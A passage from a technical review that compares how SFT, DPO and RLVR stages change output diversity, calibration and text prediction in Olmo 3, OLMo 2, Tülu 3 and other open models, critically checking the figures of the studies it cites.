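| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | −39, +21, −37 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | −73, −7, +9 | −73, −4, 0 |
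| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | −49, −9, −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | −65, −11, −1 |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct's diversity as collapsing at DPO. DPO removed more of the base model's diversity than SFT on six of the 15 tasks. On the other nine, which include stories, contested topics, general requests and code generation, SFT removed more, as it did in Think. The evidence that the two lineages collapse at different stages therefore comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, questions about misconceptions and CRUXEval.

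GSM8K alone accounts for about half of Instruct's average loss of diversity during RLVR. DPO had made the model's GSM8K answers more varied, and RLVR then made them less varied than before DPO. In Think, RLVR made answers slightly more varied on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty lets a model produce again the responses that SFT and DPO had suppressed. However, Instruct lost diversity under the same kind of RLVR, also without the penalty. No run with the penalty is available for comparison.

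### More varied words, fewer meanings

While the answers' meanings converged, their wording often became more varied. On stories, EAD, which counts distinct runs of words, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score, the effective number of different stories among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The finished Think model had a higher EAD than the base model on ten of the 15 tasks, all except one set of news summaries, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

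Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied words to say the same thing, like the model that recommends a dog in four different ways. Some of the rise in EAD may only mean that the finished models no longer get stuck repeating phrases, as base models often do at low temperatures. The base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 at its recommended settings but 0.23 at the main test's settings.

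The NLI scores, which compare what responses claim, fell on most tasks but by much less than embedding distance. (The Alpaca scores given earlier as EAD scores, 0.68 for the base model and 0.78 for Instruct's SFT checkpoint, are NLI scores. The EAD scores are 0.51 and 0.57.) An NLI score above 1 means that the responses contradict one another more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, although their embeddings had moved close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a range of opinions or just inconsistency.

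They suggest that Think lost so much diversity on PRISM because it learned from only two models, which could hardly represent the full range of views on contested topics. But Instruct learned from more sources and also kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. Either the additional sources contained similar views, or something else in the training reduced diversity.

### Answering without the reasoning

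Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are similar because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion each time before answering. They began each response from the three Think checkpoints with an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer at once. They report that this restored no diversity and conclude that the collapse is in the weights, not the format.

Their own scores support this on most tasks but not on summaries. For the finished Think model, embedding distances changed as follows:

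| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

On Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning brought back 84% of the lost distance, but the summaries got much worse. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose Think's Reddit summaries over the reference summaries 38% of the time when Think wrote them with reasoning and 13% of the time when it wrote them without. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the restored variety may consist of bad summaries.

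Across all 15 tasks, suppressing the reasoning recovered about 12% of the diversity that Think had lost. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry and HumanEval. On mathematics, the NLI scores rose while embedding distances barely moved. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model was giving varied wrong answers, not finding new methods.

The test is limited because Think never learned to answer without reasoning, so an empty block is unfamiliar to it. The test also can't separate the effects of the data and the objective, since both act through the weights. One such test isn't enough to support the abstract's conclusion that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". In other post-trained models, removing the chat template and asking for several answers at once each restored a good deal of variety without changing the weights.

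### Removed errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 responses and over only the correct ones, to see how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in Instruct. Among correct responses it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. About 65% of the loss therefore came from correct responses becoming more alike, and the rest came from removing errors.

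The same calculation for the finished Instruct model gives:

| Task | All responses, base to Instruct | Correct responses, base to Instruct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
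| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their text, 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. For MBPP they give 38%, which is 100% minus 62%, so they may have swapped the two parts.

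HumanEval is the only task on which nearly all the lost variety came from errors, and its base-model figures are the least reliable. The base model's accuracy there is 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. If the lower figure is right, the base model rarely solved a problem twice, and its score for correct programs comes from very few problems. However, a comparison of program structure also supports the HumanEval finding. Correct HumanEval programs were about as varied in structure for Instruct as for the base model (0.59 for both), while on MBPP the score fell from 0.93 to 0.69.

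A more general weakness is that each model's score for correct answers covers only the problems it solved at least twice. The finished models solve more problems, including harder ones, so the models' scores are averages over different problems. Comparing the models only on problems that all of them solved at least twice would remove this difference.

The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly and take the most frequent answer, which is a common practice. On GSM8K, this raised the base model from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%, partly because Think had few errors left to correct. A fairer comparison is between Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, which both solved about 49% of the algebra problems in one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most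 frequent answer added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for Think.

On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging confidently on the misconception. But the base model's score also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, although its answers were about as varied as its Reddit summaries. A wrong answer wins the vote if it is the most common one, so voting can lower a score even when the model's answers have not lost diversity.

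For stories and contested topics, there is no program to sort good answers from bad. The judge model preferred both assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. So the base model's wider range included many stories that a reader might not miss, but the comparison can't measure how much of that range was worth keeping.

### What RL-Zero kept and what it learned

RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes little of the loss of diversity, because these models also stayed close to the base model in ability. Training that changes a model's answers very little will also preserve their variety. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On IFEval, five of the six met the constraints in 46% to 49% of cases, compared with 45% for the base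 model.

The more informative cases are those in which RLVR clearly taught the model something, and they disagree:

- RL-Zero-Code 3.1 went from solving almost none of the HumanEval problems to solving 66%. Its responses as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's, but the embedding distance among correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.
- RL-Zero-IF, trained on instruction-following, raised IFEval accuracy from 45% to 60%, and its correct responses became more varied, from 0.333 to 0.371.
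- RL-Zero-General wrote replies to general requests that the judge model preferred to the base model's 77% of the time. The distance between its replies fell by half, from 0.319 to 0.155, which is close to the level of the two SFT checkpoints.

The last result is not entirely clear. The Vendi score on the same requests fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so much of the drop in distance may come from a few very unusual replies by the base model. The RL-Zero models for code and instruction-following also lost nearly half their distance on these requests without a similar gain in quality, while the two longer-trained models lost almost none.

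Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained on code kept less diversity (88%) than those trained on instruction-following (99%), with mathematics in between. They suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. With only a few models and one training run for each, the order could also be due to chance.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* reports much worse results for RLVR on its own. After eight passes over the training problems, the number of different correct solutions beyond the first found in eight attempts had fallen by 98% to 99% for a half-billion-parameter model and by 42% to 72% for larger ones. In some cases, the chance of finding at least one correct solution had risen.

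The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. RL-Zero's 93% is an average over 15 tasks, and each model trained for only some of them. Rewards for mathematics are unlikely to change a model's stories much, and the mathematics model kept about 100% of the base model's diversity in stories. The other study counts distinct correct solutions on the kinds of task the models trained on, which is where RLVR would remove them. RL-Zero therefore shows that RLVR need not reduce diversity on every kind of task, but it doesn't show that RLVR preserves different solutions to the problems it trains on.

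A model with a wide spread can still have changed in other ways. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well RL-Zero-Code recalled information from the prompt over 2,400 training steps. Under a load of ten, recall fell from 59% to 51%.

### Whether the data decides

Karouzos and colleagues state their main result early in the abstract as the location of the collapse "co-varies with data composition", and at the end as the collapse is "determined during training by data composition". The first description fits the evidence, at least for the averages. The second is a causal claim, and supporting it would require models that differ only in their data.

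Such a comparison isn't possible at the SFT stage because Instruct's SFT checkpoint had already been trained on Think's data, so it reflects both datasets and their order. If the Allen Institute had trained Instruct directly from the base model, Instruct might have lost less than 38%, because it would have avoided the 62% drop. It might also have lost more, if the second round of training disrupted patterns learned in the first.

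Instruct's SFT stage started from an already narrow model and used the same objective as Think's, but it raised diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT therefore doesn't always narrow a model, which agrees with the experiments that changed only the spread of the examples. Instruct's SFT checkpoint regained more than 70% of the lost diversity on algebra, geometry, misconception questions, CRUXEval and one set of news summaries, but less than 20% on stories, contested topics, general requests and programming. On IFEval and WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, it became slightly narrower.

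Three things complicate the credit that this step gives to the data:

- **The answers took a different form.** Think's SFT checkpoint reasons first and Instruct's does not. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the embedding distance was 0.120 for Think's checkpoint and 0.190 for Instruct's. When Think's checkpoint also had to answer at once, it scored 0.147. Nearly two-fifths of the gap disappeared, so the format does affect the comparison, contrary to what Karouzos and colleagues conclude.
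- **Some of the new variety was poor.** For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the judge model preferred Think's summaries to the references 97% of the time and Instruct's only 20% of the time. On Reddit posts, however, Instruct's were better. In algebra, the distance among correct answers doubled, from 0.051 to 0.110, so there the gain did not come only from errors.
- **The datasets differ in more than the number of sources.** Instruct's data added examples of calling external software functions, left out the reasoning, and covered a different mix of subjects. Any of these could have affected the spread.

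Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to collect SFT answers from more models. The advice is sensible given other work on SFT, but their own results for the finished models don't support it. Instruct, with its broader data, kept 34% of the base model's diversity, while Think, with two teachers, kept 38%. They acknowledge that data affected when and how sharply diversity fell, but not its final level. Even this is uncertain, because both models were trained from the same narrow SFT checkpoint, which may be why they ended up with similar diversity.

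The missing model is not hard to make. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model trained on, fine-tuned the Olmo 3 base model on the Instruct SFT data for two passes. Sampling from such a model on the same 15 tasks would show how much Instruct's SFT data narrows the base model's outputs when Think's data doesn't come first. Testing the effect of the number of sources would also require fine-tuning copies of the base model on identical prompts, with answers from two models in one case and from many in the other.

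### The four OLMo 2 checkpoints

The OLMo 2 lineage is simpler, because each checkpoint trained directly from the one before. Before Khoriaty and colleagues scored its 7-billion-parameter version, they registered three predictions:

- SFT would reduce diversity, because it moves the model toward the style of a helpful assistant.
- DPO would reduce it further, because preference data favors typical text.
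- The finished model would be less diverse than the base model.

All three predictions held on both sets of prompts. SFT accounted for 76% of the total loss of diversity on general requests and 63% on the NoveltyBench prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues had made no prediction about the difference between the DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and they treat that comparison as exploratory.

The results did not depend on matching response lengths. All three predicted differences remained highly significant in the full responses to all 300 prompts.

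A more serious problem is that incoherent text can raise the score. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on artificial sets of responses with known variety. A set of several kinds of coherent text scored 0.19, while a set that mixed coherent and incoherent texts scored 0.41. The score's coherence factor was too weak to correct for this. If a base model sometimes drifts off topic or becomes incoherent, the score would overstate its diversity and exaggerate the loss from SFT. Embedding distance and EAD also fell on the same responses, which is some evidence that the loss is real.

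EAD falls in OLMo 2 but rises in Olmo 3. The OLMo 2 responses were sampled at temperature 1 and were at most 100 tokens long, so the base model had less chance to get stuck in a loop. This fits the suspicion that repetitive base model outputs explain part of the rise in Olmo 3, though the models and prompts also differ.

### Where the studies of open checkpoints agree

In most of the stage-by-stage measurements, the largest loss of diversity occurs during SFT. This holds for Think, for OLMo 2 7B by two different measures, and for poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. DPO usually reduces diversity further. RLVR after SFT and DPO tends to make little further difference to general diversity, though it may affect the diversity of solutions to the problems it trains on.

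There are large exceptions. In OLMo 2 13B, DPO lowered the branching factor more than SFT did. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO when they compared whole stories with human ones. In Instruct, DPO had the larger effect on some tasks and SFT on others. Model size, the measure and the task can therefore each change which stage appears to reduce diversity the most, even when researchers didn't deliberately vary the data.

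These studies are also not fully independent, because the Allen Institute post-trained OLMo, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and reuses data. About 220,000 examples in Olmo 3's instruction data come from mathematics sets made for Tülu 3, according to the partial list of sources in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The preference pairs draw largely on the same collections as the SFT examples. If some feature of this shared data causes the loss of diversity at SFT, all of these models would show it. Repeating the studies on another developer's models would be a better check, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* names Instella as another family with checkpoints for the separate stages.

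SFT also brings the largest change in some abilities unrelated to diversity. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested the same four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on recalling information from the prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 times, the SFT checkpoint 58, and the DPO and RLVR checkpoints 49 and 48. SFT thus removes the most diversity and also makes the model much better at using information in the prompt, and one can't tell the two changes apart from a lower diversity score alone.

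## Calibration, text prediction and imitation of people: what is known stage by stage

Researchers have measured diversity at separate stages of post-training more often than any other property of a predictor. They have measured calibration stage by stage in two model lineages, and several experiments compare how different training methods affect it. The main study of text prediction compares only base models with finished ones.

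### Calibration from the base model to RLVR

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew wide attention to the loss of calibration. It compared the model before and after post-training and found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well afterwards. The comparison couldn't show which stage of post-training was responsible because it included no measurements between those two points.

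Nakkiran and colleagues tested three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with the log loss. But the theory doesn't rule out calibration after DPO, and results from one lineage aren't enough to conclude that DPO always removes it.

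In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series, the four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, on 22,267 factual questions at temperature 0. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The fourth column below shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
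|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 at SFT, 621 at DPO and 852 at RLVR. The largest proportional increase came at SFT, though DPO added the most errors. Confident right answers also became almost four times as common, so the error count overstates the decline. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by about four points at SFT, between three and four at DPO and two at RLVR. The decline in this lineage was gradual, and no single stage accounts for most of it.

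Even the final 13% doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. The answers averaged about three tokens, and three tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 86%. A calibrated model could therefore be wrong on up to 14% of such answers, though probably fewer, because many confident answers would be well above the threshold.

A more standard measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size. A model that is always 99% sure and right 80% of the time has an error of 0.19. Huang and colleagues report this measure only for base models and finished assistants. For example, it rose from 0.018 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model to 0.262 for Meta's assistant version. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because their tables are inconsistent. The same base model makes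 38 confident errors in one table, 23 in another and 63 in the series above, and the assistants are less accurate than the base models in one table but more accurate in another.

In their second series, also based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT doesn't show that SFT preserved calibration, because the SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens instead of three, and uncertainty about the wording lowered its average probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

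To avoid the problem of length, Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 at SFT and to 0.70 at DPO. This works for answers that consist of a name. When a model answers in sentences, the first token may only be "The", and certainty about that word is weak evidence of certainty about the fact that follows. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided both problems by grouping answers by meaning, so their comparison, which points to DPO, is the better evidence on Mistral-7B.

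Part of the overconfidence in finished assistants comes from the chat template. Huang and colleagues also ran three assistants with the same bare prompts as their base models:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Assistant with template | Assistant with bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights account for the dominant share of the overconfidence. The weights clearly matter too, since the assistants still made between four and fourteen times as many confident errors as the base models without the template.

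Narrowing a model's distribution over answers doesn't always make calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics. The most common of the 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality. Putting more probability on that answer would bring confidence closer to accuracy. On harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, the same change would make the model overconfident.

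### The same stage with a different objective

SFT alone can make calibration worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned base models on public instruction datasets and tested them on questions they answered correctly only 11% to 17% of the time. Ordinary SFT raised the calibration error in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Most increases were small, such as from 0.089 to 0.099 for Mistral-7B after training on Alpaca. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose from 0.253 to 0.476 after training on Alpaca and to 0.310 after training on OpenHermes, although its accuracy hardly changed.

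The study then repeated the training with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a small part of its probability on tokens other than the one in the example. With 10% smoothing, Llama's calibration error after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 0.151, lower than before any fine-tuning. The stage and the examples were the same, so whether SFT harmed calibration depended on whether the training targets were smoothed.

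Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on identical training data. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so their results show how each method changes a finished assistant. On four tasks with fixed answer options, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label. On the other three, the model judged its own answer, and they used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

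| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but calibration error fell under all three methods. Only DPO made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often.

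SFT had an advantage partly because the training data covered all seven test tasks and included examples in which the model judged its own answers, which taught it how often "Yes" was correct in this setting. The experiment shows that SFT can repair overconfidence left by earlier training, but not that SFT on ordinary conversations would do so. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same contrast on decision tasks, where GRPO gave higher accuracy but left most confidence values close to 1, while SFT made them more reliable.

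*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that a model's calibration error can fall as its accuracy rises, even if it remains overconfident. The study used reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) to train the finished OLMo 2 7B assistant on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, and calibration error fell from 0.79 to 0.38. But a model with that accuracy would also have an error of 0.38 if it were completely certain of every answer, because 38% of its answers would be wrong. On other tasks, accuracy rose only from 47.8% to 50.8%, and calibration error stayed at 0.48. Training that also rewarded calibration reduced that error to 0.20 with nearly the same accuracy. RLVR can therefore improve calibration if the reward includes it.

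Calibration also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained simple models to predict random outcomes with known probabilities. Calibration error was below 0.01 with PPO and RLOO, and 0.24 with GRPO. GRPO pushed predictions to the highest allowed value when the true probability was above one half, and to the lowest when it was below. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards made its predictions as well calibrated as those of the other two.

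The yes-or-no question from the start of the report shows why the division matters. Suppose that "yes" is right 80% of the time, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. A group contains two predictions, 80% and 99%. As before, the bolder prediction does better by 0.21 on each "yes" and worse by 3.0 on each "no", so the honest one wins on average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1, so the size of the rare, large loss disappears. The bolder prediction then has an average advantage of

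0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6,

and training moves the model toward it. This mechanism applies where a model predicts uncertain outcomes. On a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, a correct solution always earns the reward, and GRPO's narrowing has the other causes already described.

Huang and colleagues modified the DPO loss to limit the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, with a limit that varied with the model's uncertainty. When they trained Mistral-7B for several passes, the modified loss produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO, a difference of 850. This supports the view that some of DPO's overconfidence comes from its objective, at least when the model sees the same pairs repeatedly.

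### Predicting text that someone else wrote

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether assistants can still predict text as well as the base models they were built on. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their assistant versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC news, scientific papers and conversations with chatbots. The assistants predicted the text worse than their base models did, even in the chatbot conversations.

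Overconfidence alone could have raised the assistants' perplexity, even if they still ranked the likely words in the right order. To check this, Li and colleagues used passages that test whether a model can predict the last word, and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 in the chat version for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

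This result shows that, at least in Llama 2, post-training changed more than the effective temperature. Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens but not their order, so lowering it would not have changed how the base model ranked the words. The result bears on the suggestion that text-davinci-002 had merely acquired a lower effective temperature.

The loss also persisted when Li and colleagues trained both the base models and the assistants further on text from the same sources as the tests. The assistants had started behind the base models, however, so longer training might have closed the gap.

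How narrow the assistants' predictions were depended on the text. When a Llama 2 chat model continued its own writing, it gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for the base model. On human text, the chat model spread non-negligible probability over slightly more tokens than the base model did. A chat model's predictions of human text can therefore become less accurate without becoming narrower.

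Li and colleagues think there may be an unavoidable tradeoff. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to keep its own later text predictable, which it can do by returning to familiar passages. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the chat models often used the same long phrases in the same order, with varied text in between. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. The base models repeated phrases across answers much less, even after the researchers adjusted sampling to equalize the variety of short phrases.

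The repeated passages are good evidence of how assistants organize their answers, but they don't show that a good assistant must be a poor predictor. A model could in principle write predictably as an assistant and still assign accurate probabilities to the possible continuations of a news story. Comparing existing models isn't enough to show that this is impossible.

The comparison also cannot identify the stage, because it has no checkpoint between the base models and the assistants. The chatbot conversations offer only a hint that a stage after SFT was responsible. In the experiments of Springer and colleagues, more SFT improved the prediction of an assistant's held-out replies. If SFT had the same effect here, a later stage must have worsened prediction by more than SFT improved it. But the conversations may have differed too much from the SFT data for SFT to help. Wu and colleagues'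 perplexity test of ProRL isolated RLVR, but it covered only mathematical reasoning.

### Predicting people and writing as other people

Most evidence on human participants also doesn't isolate a training stage. The gap that Binz and colleagues found between base and post-trained models grew over generations of Qwen models, but developers may change every stage between generations, so we can't attribute the growth to any one stage.

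The comparison of four OLMo 2 checkpoints on survey answers separates the training stages, but its results differed between surveys. Centaur and the survey models of Skobelev and colleagues are more informative because they show that imitation improves a model's predictions of people when the examples are people's own responses. Ordinary SFT data may make those predictions worse because it contains an assistant's answers instead of a population's, though these experiments don't test that directly.

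Hamilton used 4,374 stories to test whether a model can write in the voices of many different authors. Each of the three OpenAI models wrote 1,458 stories, one for each combination of requested author, audience, type of story and wording of the prompt. Hamilton describes mode collapse that increases with each version. However, only gpt-3.5-turbo was clearly repetitive, even though text-davinci-003 had also been trained with RLHF.

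OpenAI said it fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation, but it has not published the data or the training stages. The extra repetition could come from new demonstrations, new preference data, longer training or a different starting model.

The measure also has weaknesses. The topics that the software found in the older models' stories consisted largely of common words such as "said" and "just", which could mean the stories were either varied or incoherent. A third of the prompts asked for a folktale, so a group built around "kofi, tree, village, man" may partly be due to gpt-3.5-turbo following the instruction better. The study has only one story per combination, which is too few to compare how much a model varies for one author with how much it varies between authors. Log loss on text by many real writers would test more directly whether a model can still represent them. On that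 test, Li and colleagues found a decline in performance on all their sources of text, again without separating the stages.

### Recalling facts from the prompt

Some kinds of prediction improve during post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses prompts that list several people or things, each with a one-word task, then add distracting text and end with a line such as "The task for Anna is:". The model succeeds if it ranks the right word above the 24 other possible tasks. The prompt determines the right word, so a good predictor should put nearly all its probability on it.

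OLMo 2 7B's failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials at SFT and hardly changed later. The researchers used the same test for all four checkpoints, so a change in method can't explain the drop. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier meant to identify the right answer from the model's internal activations. Its accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and then leveled off. SFT therefore seems to have improved the model's output and also made the right answer easier to read from its activations.

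Lower entropy improves prediction when the context determines what comes next, as in this test, but worsens it when several continuations remain likely. The fall in first-token entropy in Tülu 3 therefore does not by itself mean that the model predicts worse.

The researchers call these comparisons observational and say they don't isolate the effect of any training objective. The gain might come from practice on the many requests in SFT data whose answers depend on details in the prompt, rather than from any special property of imitation. Some of the raw data and code was also missing from the release, which makes the results harder to check.

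RL-Zero-Code's recall fell from 59% to 51% during training, but this drop is less certain than the gain from SFT. Each figure comes from 300 trials, so the drop is only about twice its standard error, and there was only one training run. If the drop is real, training on code made the model slightly worse at a task that the code rewards did not directly test.

It is unclear whether the model lost the information or stopped using it. In one analysis, a probe retrained at each step showed no clear trend. In another, the retrained probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 79%, and the accuracy of a probe trained only once, on the base model, fell further, to 71%. The larger fall means the model's internal representation had changed from the one the old probe was trained on, but neither probe can show why the model gave more wrong answers.
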